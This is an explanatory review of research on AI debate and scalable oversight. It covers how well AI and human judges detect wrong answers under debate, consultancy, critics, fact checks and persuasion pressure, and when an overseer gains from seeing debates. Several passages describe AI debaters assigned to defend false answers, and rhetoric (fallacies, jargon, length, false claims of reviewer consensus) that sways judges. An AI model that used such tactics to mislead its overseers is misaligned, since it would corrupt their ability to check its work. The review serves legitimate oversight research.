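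Most of the increase in false acceptance came from rounds in which both solutions were wrong. The judge was right in 62% of these rounds after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako explain that the judge sees two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right.

That conclusion would be sound if exactly one program had to be right, because a fatal flaw in the first would then prove that the second works. When both can be wrong, a flaw in the first doesn't show whether the second works. Two programmers can therefore be truthful about each other's mistakes and still lead a judge to approve a program that fails. A debate over a fixed pair of answers doesn't reveal this problem, because the experimenter has made sure that one of them is right.

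Elasky and Nakasako also found preliminary signs that their judges were biased toward calling both solutions correct. If they were, training the judge might help more than improving the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy in only one condition, on ARC-AGI puzzles with a single proposed solution, when the GPT-5 debaters used the best of four attempts at each speech. This selection raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Better speeches may therefore help debate on tasks hard enough for the debaters to disagree about. On the programming tasks with one solution, the same selection slightly favoured consultancy. The researchers also acknowledge that picking the best of four speeches is only a rough substitute for training a model to debate.

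When two models argued over whether a program was correct, they also often exposed a fault in the task itself. The researchers found that 171 of the 1,140 original programming tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Judges' verdicts were 20 to 25 points more accurate on a repaired version of the tasks. A debate that would mislead a judge who only had to pick a verdict might therefore still be useful to someone writing or checking a test.

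### When a critic helps

In their later study with Naman Goyal, the same researchers changed the second speaker's role. One model proposed a solution and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether to agree, and the judge had to say whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The code tasks came from programming contests and the logic tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

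The gains in the table are in F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
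| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant and the last two differences were not. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says.

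The test of the first condition compared the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution with the critic's decisions to agree or disagree. The critic did better than the judge in the three pairs where debate helped. In the other two, it was slightly worse or ahead by less than a point, so it had almost nothing to add. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

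The table shows the second condition. Judges in the first three pairs nearly always checked for themselves, with or without a critic. Judges in the last two pairs checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

*When does debate help a weak judge* gives an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, tested three points with a total of three, found that the total had to be at least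 five, and rejected the program.

In the other example, a program gave the right output for every number except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, although the program had no such rule, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge could have confirmed the critic's evidence by checking one line of code.

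Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the full debate. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting their debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. For a single verdict, one independent critique therefore seems able to replace a debate while using less computation, although longer exchanges might still be useful for training debaters.

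Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable ones. The gain for the larger Qwen models shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge did better after consultancy.

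The critics were also free to say what they thought, and none had an assigned reason to lie. In the successful pairs, judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by copying its opinion. An overseer needs a separate judge mainly because the critic might be lying. The judges' high rates of checking suggest that they might have caught a dishonest critic, but the experiment didn't test this.

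### Why the two studies disagree

The most visible difference between the two studies is that only one has a rival solution. In that study, two proposers each defend a program, so their dispute looks like a contest that one of them must win. The other study uses a critic with no program of its own, which may agree with the solution or give the judge one claim to check about it.

But the earlier study also tried a single proposer with a critic. Debate did worse than consultancy in five of those eight conditions too, so removing the rival solution can't explain the whole improvement. The later study also used harder tasks and mostly stronger judges. The GPT-5 debaters in the earlier study solved most of the programming tasks, which left little room for a critic to help.

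The judge's ability probably matters a good deal. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate never gave it an advantage over consultancy. The studies also measured performance differently, the earlier one by accuracy and the later one by F1. They differ in too many ways for us to tell how much each difference contributed.

Neither study repeats the comparison with an uninformed judge that first made debate look promising. A judge who can see the whole program needs help finding the line that fails. When a story is hidden, the judge instead needs quotations from it, and a debater can supply those even to a judge who reasons badly.

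### Fact checks that misled the judge

A judge who wants to check a claim also needs a reliable way to do it. The hidden-source experiment mentioned at the start shows how checking can go wrong. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three invented continents three times, with one copy always defending a wrong answer. Each continent had a page-long description, which the judge never saw. After the debate, the judge could ask another copy of the model, which did see the description, a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the text supported a particular statement.

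| Fact checks allowed | Wrong side won, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Wrong side won, Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experiment compares different amounts of checking within a debate, but all these judges heard a debate. We therefore can't tell from it whether either judge would have done better without the arguments.

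The fact-checking model caused some of the extra errors. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said that someone had paid it but didn't mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The model answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. Mistakes like this accounted for about 60% of the cases where the stronger judge was right without fact checks and wrong with them.

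The other cause was the judge's choice of what to check. It would pick a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, confirm it, and then trust the rest of that debater's case. This accounted for about 80% of the weaker judge's new errors. A better fact-checker would not have prevented them, because the existing one's answers were correct.

The stronger judge also had almost no room to improve. Without fact checks it was right in 312 debates and wrong in 6, so even a fairly reliable source of new information was likely to change more right verdicts to wrong than wrong to right. The weaker judge had more errors to fix and still got worse, although its changes were smaller and could be due to chance.

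The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the wrong side's true chance of winning had stayed at 5.3%, as with five checks, it would still have lost all 39 about one time in eight. The results fit the idea that a little checking is worse than none and that a lot is better, but they are weak evidence that a lot is better.

### Explanations that lower the bar

An ordinary explanation can make a judge more likely to accept an answer, even if the explanation points to no misleading fact and the judge has all the evidence needed to reject the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 14 AI models that can interpret images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer. Only the explanation that came with the answer changed.

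Of the 180 proposed answers in the main test, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The table shows the average share that the judges accepted.

| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

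Explanations made the judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. On average, their decision criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong (d′) did not clearly change.

This change lowered overall accuracy by less than two points from 58.3%, but the effect depends on the share of proposed answers that are right. If 80% had been right, a plain justification would have raised accuracy from about 70% to 76% at the same acceptance rates. If only 20% had been right, accuracy would have fallen from about 49% to 41%. An overseer who uses a judge mainly to catch a weak system's mistakes would therefore lose the most accuracy.

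The text had this effect only when it supported the particular answer. Generic text about having examined the image carefully made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much less willing. Arguments that used persuasive techniques such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority worked no better on average than a plain justification.

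Judge models lost accuracy even when they could answer the questions themselves, which is close to the informed reviewer's situation. On their own, they answered 93.2% of a set of easy questions correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers presented without an explanation, and 77% of those presented with a persuasive explanation.

Only two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers in the main test when they saw explanations, and Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not reliably. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by a point.

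No explanation in this study argued against the proposed answer, and all but the generic and borrowed texts supported it. The results therefore cover only one-sided advocacy and don't show what effect an opponent would have had. They do suggest why consultancy makes judges more accepting. In Elasky and Nakasako's programming setup, giving each solution its own advocate raised false acceptance by 9 points, close to the 12 to 14 points here. The further rise to 90% came only when the advocates answered each other, so having a plausible explanation for each solution can't account for most of that rise.

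### Verdicts under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested how AI judges respond when someone challenges their verdicts. Nine leading models judged whether pieces of text were harmful, toxic, written by AI or politically evasive. The researchers then disputed each verdict for up to ten turns. In some versions, they repeated a script that expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to experts or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another, an AI persuader adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

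The scripts changed between 25% and 71% of verdicts, and the adaptive persuader changed between 62% and 91%. Trivial variations, such as asking again or reordering the arguments, changed only 2% to 9%, so the judges weren't answering at random. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdicts least often under trivial variations but was among the easier models to sway with sustained pressure.

Where the researchers knew the correct label, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. The challenger always opposed the judge's first verdict, so a judge who started out right in 70% of cases, and gave up right and wrong verdicts equally easily, would also make 70% of its changes in the wrong direction. The figures are what we would expect if the judges responded to pressure without telling good challenges from bad ones, so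 they don't mean that falsehoods were more persuasive than truths.

The researchers had also chosen difficult, borderline items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the scripts changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective, changing 70.3% of verdicts compared with 69.7%. Because no opponent defended the judge's first verdict, the study tested sustained one-sided pressure rather than debate.

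The best predictor of an unstable verdict was disagreement among the nine models before anyone applied pressure. When the first verdicts were close to evenly split, judges were more likely to change their verdicts later, in every task and under every kind of pressure. The consistency of a judge's repeated answers to the same question was a weaker predictor, since a model can give the same verdict ten times in a row and still change it when someone objects.

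## Judges who hold a view before the debate begins

Meta's researchers pressured AI judges that had already reached a verdict, and nobody defended that verdict. In a debate, by contrast, one side always argues for the answer the judge already prefers. This can keep a judge from abandoning a correct answer, but it can also entrench a wrong one, so it helps to look at judges who started out right and those who started out wrong separately.

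### People who start near chance

Carro and colleagues collected judgments from 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research into them. The researchers wrote the claims so that anyone who believed the false general statement would find the false specific claim more attractive. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claims for three rounds, and the person answered again.

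Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among another 80 people, who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%). We can work out how many answers changed in each direction from the appendix, which gives the results by general belief.

| Procedure and general belief | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Right afterwards |
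|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 29 of 47 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 33 of 47 |
| Debate, false belief | 9 of 45 | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 20 of 45 |
| Consultancy, true belief | 29 of 48 | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 29 (38%) | 28 of 48 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 12 of 32 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 11 of 32 |

Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among people with a false general belief and by 9 points among those with a true one. But it corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups. People with a false belief gained more mainly because they had twice as many wrong answers to correct.

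Debate was also no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Across both beliefs, it corrected 35% of wrong answers, compared with 41% for consultancy. Its advantage was that people abandoned only 11% of their right answers after debate, compared with 44% after consultancy.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. These 92 people started below the 50% expected from guessing, while most of the other groups started at about 51%. If their low start was partly bad luck, simply answering again would have raised their accuracy somewhat, but no group was tested that way. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy is also small enough to be due to chance.

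Two more groups judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The debates led them to correct 58 of their 167 wrong answers (35%) and abandon 25 of their 157 right ones (16%). By the identity for gains and losses, a judge with these rates would benefit from debate only if her initial accuracy were below about 69%.

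Another 89 people answered a question about a different aspect of the topic after the debate. Of these, 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% on their first question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

### Models that start near 85%

The researchers also showed the debates to AI models. The five commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly without being told what to believe.

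| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

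Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 was statistically significant (p = .044).

The 92 people's accuracy rose 16 points and Claude's fell 6, although both lost about the same share of their right answers. Claude corrected a smaller share of its mistakes, but its higher starting accuracy mattered more. If the people had started at 85.3% and kept their own correction and loss rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81.5%. The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not, but much of that contrast comes from the difference in starting accuracy.

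A judge with a high baseline can still improve, as GPT-5.2 did after starting at almost the same level as Claude. It corrected more of its errors than Claude did and gave up only two right answers. However, these comparisons rest on few wrong answers, and no outside expert checked the claims. A few mislabelled claims would most distort the correction rates of the most accurate models.

Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, did worse. Their accuracy started between 68% and 74% and fell by 12, 10 and 25 points respectively, although only Gemma's drop was significant. The order of the arguments explains much of this, because a judge that tends to side with the first speaker will give up many right answers, however good the arguments are. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%.

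### Giving a model a true or false belief

Researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false general beliefs. Reading the same debates moved the copies further apart, while consultancy brought them closer together.

| Procedure and assigned belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 181 (4%) |
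| Debate, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Consultancy, true belief | 92.0% | 75.0% | 7 of 16 (44%) | 41 of 184 (22%) |
| Consultancy, false belief | 11.0% | 21.0% | 36 of 178 (20%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |

The consultant argued for each answer equally often, and Claude sometimes sided with the consultant against its own assigned belief. This lowered the accuracy of copies that had mostly been right and raised it for those that had mostly been wrong. In a debate, Claude always had an argument that fitted its assigned belief, and it usually chose that side. Copies with a false belief abandoned 23 of the 26 right answers they had first given.

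The two changes after debate were too small to be significant on their own. But when Carro and colleagues then asked about a different aspect of the topic, both groups moved significantly in the same directions. GPT-5.2 also became more polarised, with its accuracy rising from 86.4% to 99.5% with true beliefs and falling from 16.7% to 5.6% with false ones. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either kind of belief, and Gemini's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

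An assigned belief may not work like a real one. The instructions told the models to answer from a certain point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been playing an assigned role rather than failing to see the better argument. By contrast, the accuracy of people who actually held false beliefs rose from 20% to 44%.

### Juries

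A group of judges might be less likely than a single judge to abandon a right answer. Carro and colleagues first tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Discussing a debate in small groups after reading it did not improve people's accuracy further. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

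The AI juries had three or seven members. The researchers gave true general beliefs to some members and false ones to the others, so that one side or the other had a majority of one. Each member read the debate and gave an answer, and then the jury discussed the debate for three rounds. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of members in the minority changed their answers during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When these juries had to reach agreement, 54% of minority members and 5% of majority members changed their answers.

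| Jury | Minority members with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority members with a false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three members, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven members, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform juries, right minorities gave way more often than wrong ones. In juries of three, this happened even though the right minorities had been more confident than the wrong ones and faced less confident majorities. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive among copies of the same model, which would be a problem for debate, since it relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. However, the difference was not significant when they tested it directly in juries of three.

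There is better evidence that mixed juries behave differently, at least with seven members. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed juries of seven, while accuracy in uniform ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Variety may not fully explain the difference. The false beliefs were held less strongly in the mixed juries, which could have made members who were wrong easier to correct. Members of mixed juries also played people of different religions, races, genders and political views, so the benefit might not come from using different models.

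Requiring agreement lowered the accuracy of uniform three-member juries from 49.0% to 44.0%. About 4% of juries failed to agree, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which may account for much of the drop.

### Mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19

The people in these experiments knew little about mirror molecules or exascale computers, but Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Participants judged specific claims, talked to one or two copies of GPT-4o for three rounds, and judged the claims again. The correction and loss rates below are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

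| Procedure and group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. As in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people corrected no more mistakes with debate than with consultancy, but they abandoned fewer right answers. Consultancy was most harmful when the consultant argued against a right answer, which mainstream participants then abandoned 61% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time.

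Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from how the researchers chose the judges. The 51 people who judged debates had all judged consultancies before, and the researchers picked them partly for their careful reasoning. This selection doesn't affect the comparison of their answers before and after a debate, although nobody answered twice without a debate in between.

Holding mainstream views also didn't make people experts. These people started only two points ahead of the sceptics, because many of the claims concerned details that people couldn't judge from their general view of the pandemic. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

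The published version of the study also covers claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate led to 4 to 10% higher accuracy than consultancy across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims and evidently smaller on climate claims. The largest advantage, 15.2 points, was for people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19.

### When the AI has already given its answer

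An overseer's first view can also come from the AI system she is checking. If she knows it is usually right, she has good reason to expect its next answer to be right, which may make her less alert to its mistakes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI in a chat and then answered again. Half of them read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the chat. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time, and it answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

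Those who read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Neither group did better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < .001). They also moved less toward the AI's answer overall, so they may have become more sceptical of the AI rather than better at spotting its errors.

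The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the AI's inconsistency makes it harder to interpret. People ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat, so people could have succeeded just by agreeing with it.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions each, with about 20 minutes for online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons before they started searching. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't help, as people with it got 73% right and people without it got 74%.

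After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned $15 for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. For example, a wrong legal answer can cite a real rule but misapply it, and a search will confirm that the rule exists.

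Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and got 73% right on average, the same as the 106 people who had seen it. Two of the ten did better than all 106, and two did worse than almost everyone. The group was too small and its scores too varied to show whether hiding the answer helps.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that these results concern two simple procedures and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither study staged a full debate, and reading both arguments in the first study is closer to a single round of debate.

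### Manipulative rhetoric in detective cases

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by style. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. In most versions, one side also used a manipulative technique: returning to information it had presented early on, arguing with logical fallacies, using jargon, or speaking at greater length.

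The 369 participants each judged one debate. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Accuracy would therefore be about 17 points higher when the honest side used a technique than when the dishonest side did.

The estimated shift was 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for early information and 11.1 for length. None of these shifts was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to tell whether they differ. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its effect on AI judges. It is relevant to a debater trained to win, but it doesn't measure what a typical debater would achieve.

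These judges had not read the stories and knew only the facts the debaters told them, so they couldn't notice when a debater left out an inconvenient clue. They also had no prior view of the case that the debate could strengthen or undermine. The study shows that uninformed judges can be manipulated, but someone who had read the whole story might resist better.

Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%). Recognising the manipulation may have protected them. But they identified the side after giving their verdicts, so some may have named the side they had already rejected.

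Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier to solve.

### Whether confident judges are more accurate

An overseer who can't check a judge's verdict might still use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. The studies seem to disagree about whether that would work.

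In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's more confident answers were more often right. After debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though only 28% of answers were that confident. But a group's average confidence was a poor guide to whether a procedure had helped the group. Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy, while debate raised it by 10 points.

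The confidence of AI judges with assigned beliefs depended more on whether an answer fit the belief than on whether it was right. They were about 10 points more confident in answers that fit the belief than in answers that didn't, but only 3.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Copies of Claude with a false belief were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. If an overseer had kept only the verdicts these copies were most confident in, most of those verdicts would have been wrong.

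Rahman and colleagues found that people had a better Brier score after debate than after consultancy, while Recchia and colleagues found that people who read arguments for both answers had a worse score than those who only chatted with the AI (0.376 compared with 0.329). The AI's reliability can explain the difference. Suppose hearing the other side lowers a judge's confidence in the AI's answer from 80% to 60%. If the AI is right half the time, like a consultant, her average Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.26. If the AI is right 75% of the time, her score worsens from 0.19 to 0.21.

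### Why these samples can't stand in for experts

Before the debates, Carro and colleagues' participants were right about half the time, as they would be if they had guessed between the two possible answers. Their average confidence was 58 out of 100 in the main debate group. They therefore had few right answers to lose, and many of those were probably guesses. The loss rate of 16% shows how often people gave up right answers they were unsure of, not how often an expert would give up something she knows.

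An expert might be harder to talk out of her answers, whether they are right or wrong, and she would also learn less from the debaters. In a debate about whether supersonic airliners existed, a participant who had never heard of Concorde could learn that it carried passengers from 1976, which almost settles the question, while an aviation historian would already know this.

If debate corrected 35% of an expert's mistakes and she started at 90% accuracy, she would become more accurate only if she lost less than 3.9% of her right answers. A small sample of beginners could not establish a rate that low, even if they behaved like experts. Even if none of the 38 people who started out right in the main debate group had changed their minds, the true loss rate could still have been almost 8%.

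The results from AI judges can't fill the gap either. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both about 85% accurate before reading debates on the same questions, but one lost 1% of its right answers and the other lost 10%. A judge's initial accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict how many right answers the judge will keep.

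## When to withhold a debate from an overseer

To decide whether to show an overseer debates, an organisation has to measure how she responds to them, which it can't infer from her accuracy alone. It can use cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Measuring before choosing

1. Collect cases with known answers that resemble the ones she will face.
2. Have her judge each case alone, and record her verdict and her confidence.
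3. Show her a debate on a random half of the cases, and have her simply reconsider the others for comparison.
4. Calculate her baseline accuracy, correction rate and loss rate, separately for the cases she was sure and unsure about.
5. Count false acceptances and false rejections, and weight each by the harm it does.

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the overseer should see debates only on groups of cases where her baseline is below the break-even value, *r* / (*r* + *l*).

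Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 cases. She is confident about 700 of them and gets 95% of those right. She is unsure about the other 300 and gets 55% of those right. In both groups, debate corrects 40% of her wrong answers and makes 10% of her right ones wrong. The table shows how many answers she would get right on average.

| Policy | Confident cases (700) | Unsure cases (300) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
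| No debate | 665 | 165 | 830 |
| Debate on every case | 612.5 | 202.5 | 815 |
| Debate on unsure cases only | 665 | 202.5 | 867.5 |

Without debate, the overseer answers 83% of 1,000 cases correctly. This is above the break-even value of 80%, so she would get 15 fewer right if every case were debated. Debating only the cases she is unsure about would raise her total from 830 to about 868. On the cases she is confident about, debate would correct 14 mistakes but turn about 67 right answers into wrong ones.

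This policy depends on her being right more often when she feels sure. If she were right 83% of the time whether she felt sure or not, debating the 300 unsure cases would leave her with four or five fewer right answers. But the difference doesn't have to be large. With the same overall accuracy, the policy breaks even if she is right on 80% of the unsure cases and 84% of the confident ones.

A loss rate of 10% may be too low for unsure cases, because people give up guesses easily. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, people who had mostly been guessing corrected 35% of their wrong answers and lost 16% of their right ones. At those rates, debating the unsure cases would still raise the number of right answers by about 21, while debating all 1,000 cases would lower it by about 73.

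The organisation also needs enough test cases. If it measured these rates of 40% and 10% on 200 debated cases, the true break-even value could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. That range is too wide to settle whether an overseer with 83% accuracy should see every debate. It does support debating only the cases she is unsure about, as long as the rates are similar for her confident and unsure cases. But she would make only about seven confident mistakes in 200 cases, which is too few to check whether the rates are similar.

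The more accurate policy can also be the wrong one when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the overseer's 135 mistakes on the unsure cases are 60 false acceptances and 75 false rejections, and with debate she makes 80 false acceptances and 17 false rejections. She makes 38 fewer mistakes but accepts 20 more wrong answers. If a false acceptance does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a false rejection, she should not see the debates.

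The mistakes that debate removes can depend on which mistakes the judge tends to make. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three pairs of models. Two of the judges had been accepting too many wrong solutions, and debate mainly led them to reject more of these. The third judge, Opus 4.5, had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the largest change was that it accepted more of them.

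### Selective debate among AI models

Researchers have tested selective debate on AI models, mostly to save computation. These systems use debate to revise a model's own first answer rather than to advise a separate overseer, but the same calculation applies.

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) first measured the effect of having Gemini 2.0 Flash debate every question on six tests, then built a system that decides when to debate. The correction and loss rates below are calculated from their published shares of answers that changed.

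| Test | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Always debating | Debating selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% | 51% | 9% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Professional exams | 86.8% | 52% | 5% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| School mathematics | 71.3% | 67% | 20% | 76.4% | 84.8% |
| Images, outside knowledge needed | 88.3% | 42% | 4% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Images, general questions | 77.5% | 41% | 7% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
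| School science | 86.0% | 56% | 5% | 89.4% | 90.8% |

The model was below its break-even value on every test, so constant debate always helped. Selective debate was clearly better only in mathematics, where constant debate had turned the most right answers into wrong ones. There, the system debated 22% of the questions, and the model's first answer was right on only 14% of those. It avoided about four-fifths of the losses from constant debate and missed only 15% of the corrections. On the medical exams, it avoided about three-quarters of the losses but missed 40% of the corrections, so accuracy barely changed. It still used only a third as much text as constant debate.

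To decide when to debate, the system has the model argue for its answer and then against it, and rate its confidence in each side. A small classifier trained on two other question sets checks the response for 41 features, including signs of hesitation such as hedging. Fan and colleagues found that confidence scores alone were a poor guide because the model was often highly confident in wrong answers. An earlier method that debated only when confidence was below 0.8 raised accuracy in mathematics from 71.3% to only 72.6%.

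Confidence worked better in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), perhaps because the paper measured it differently, as the probability the model gave to the least certain piece of text in its final answer. In 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, the models were right 85.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was less than 0.5.

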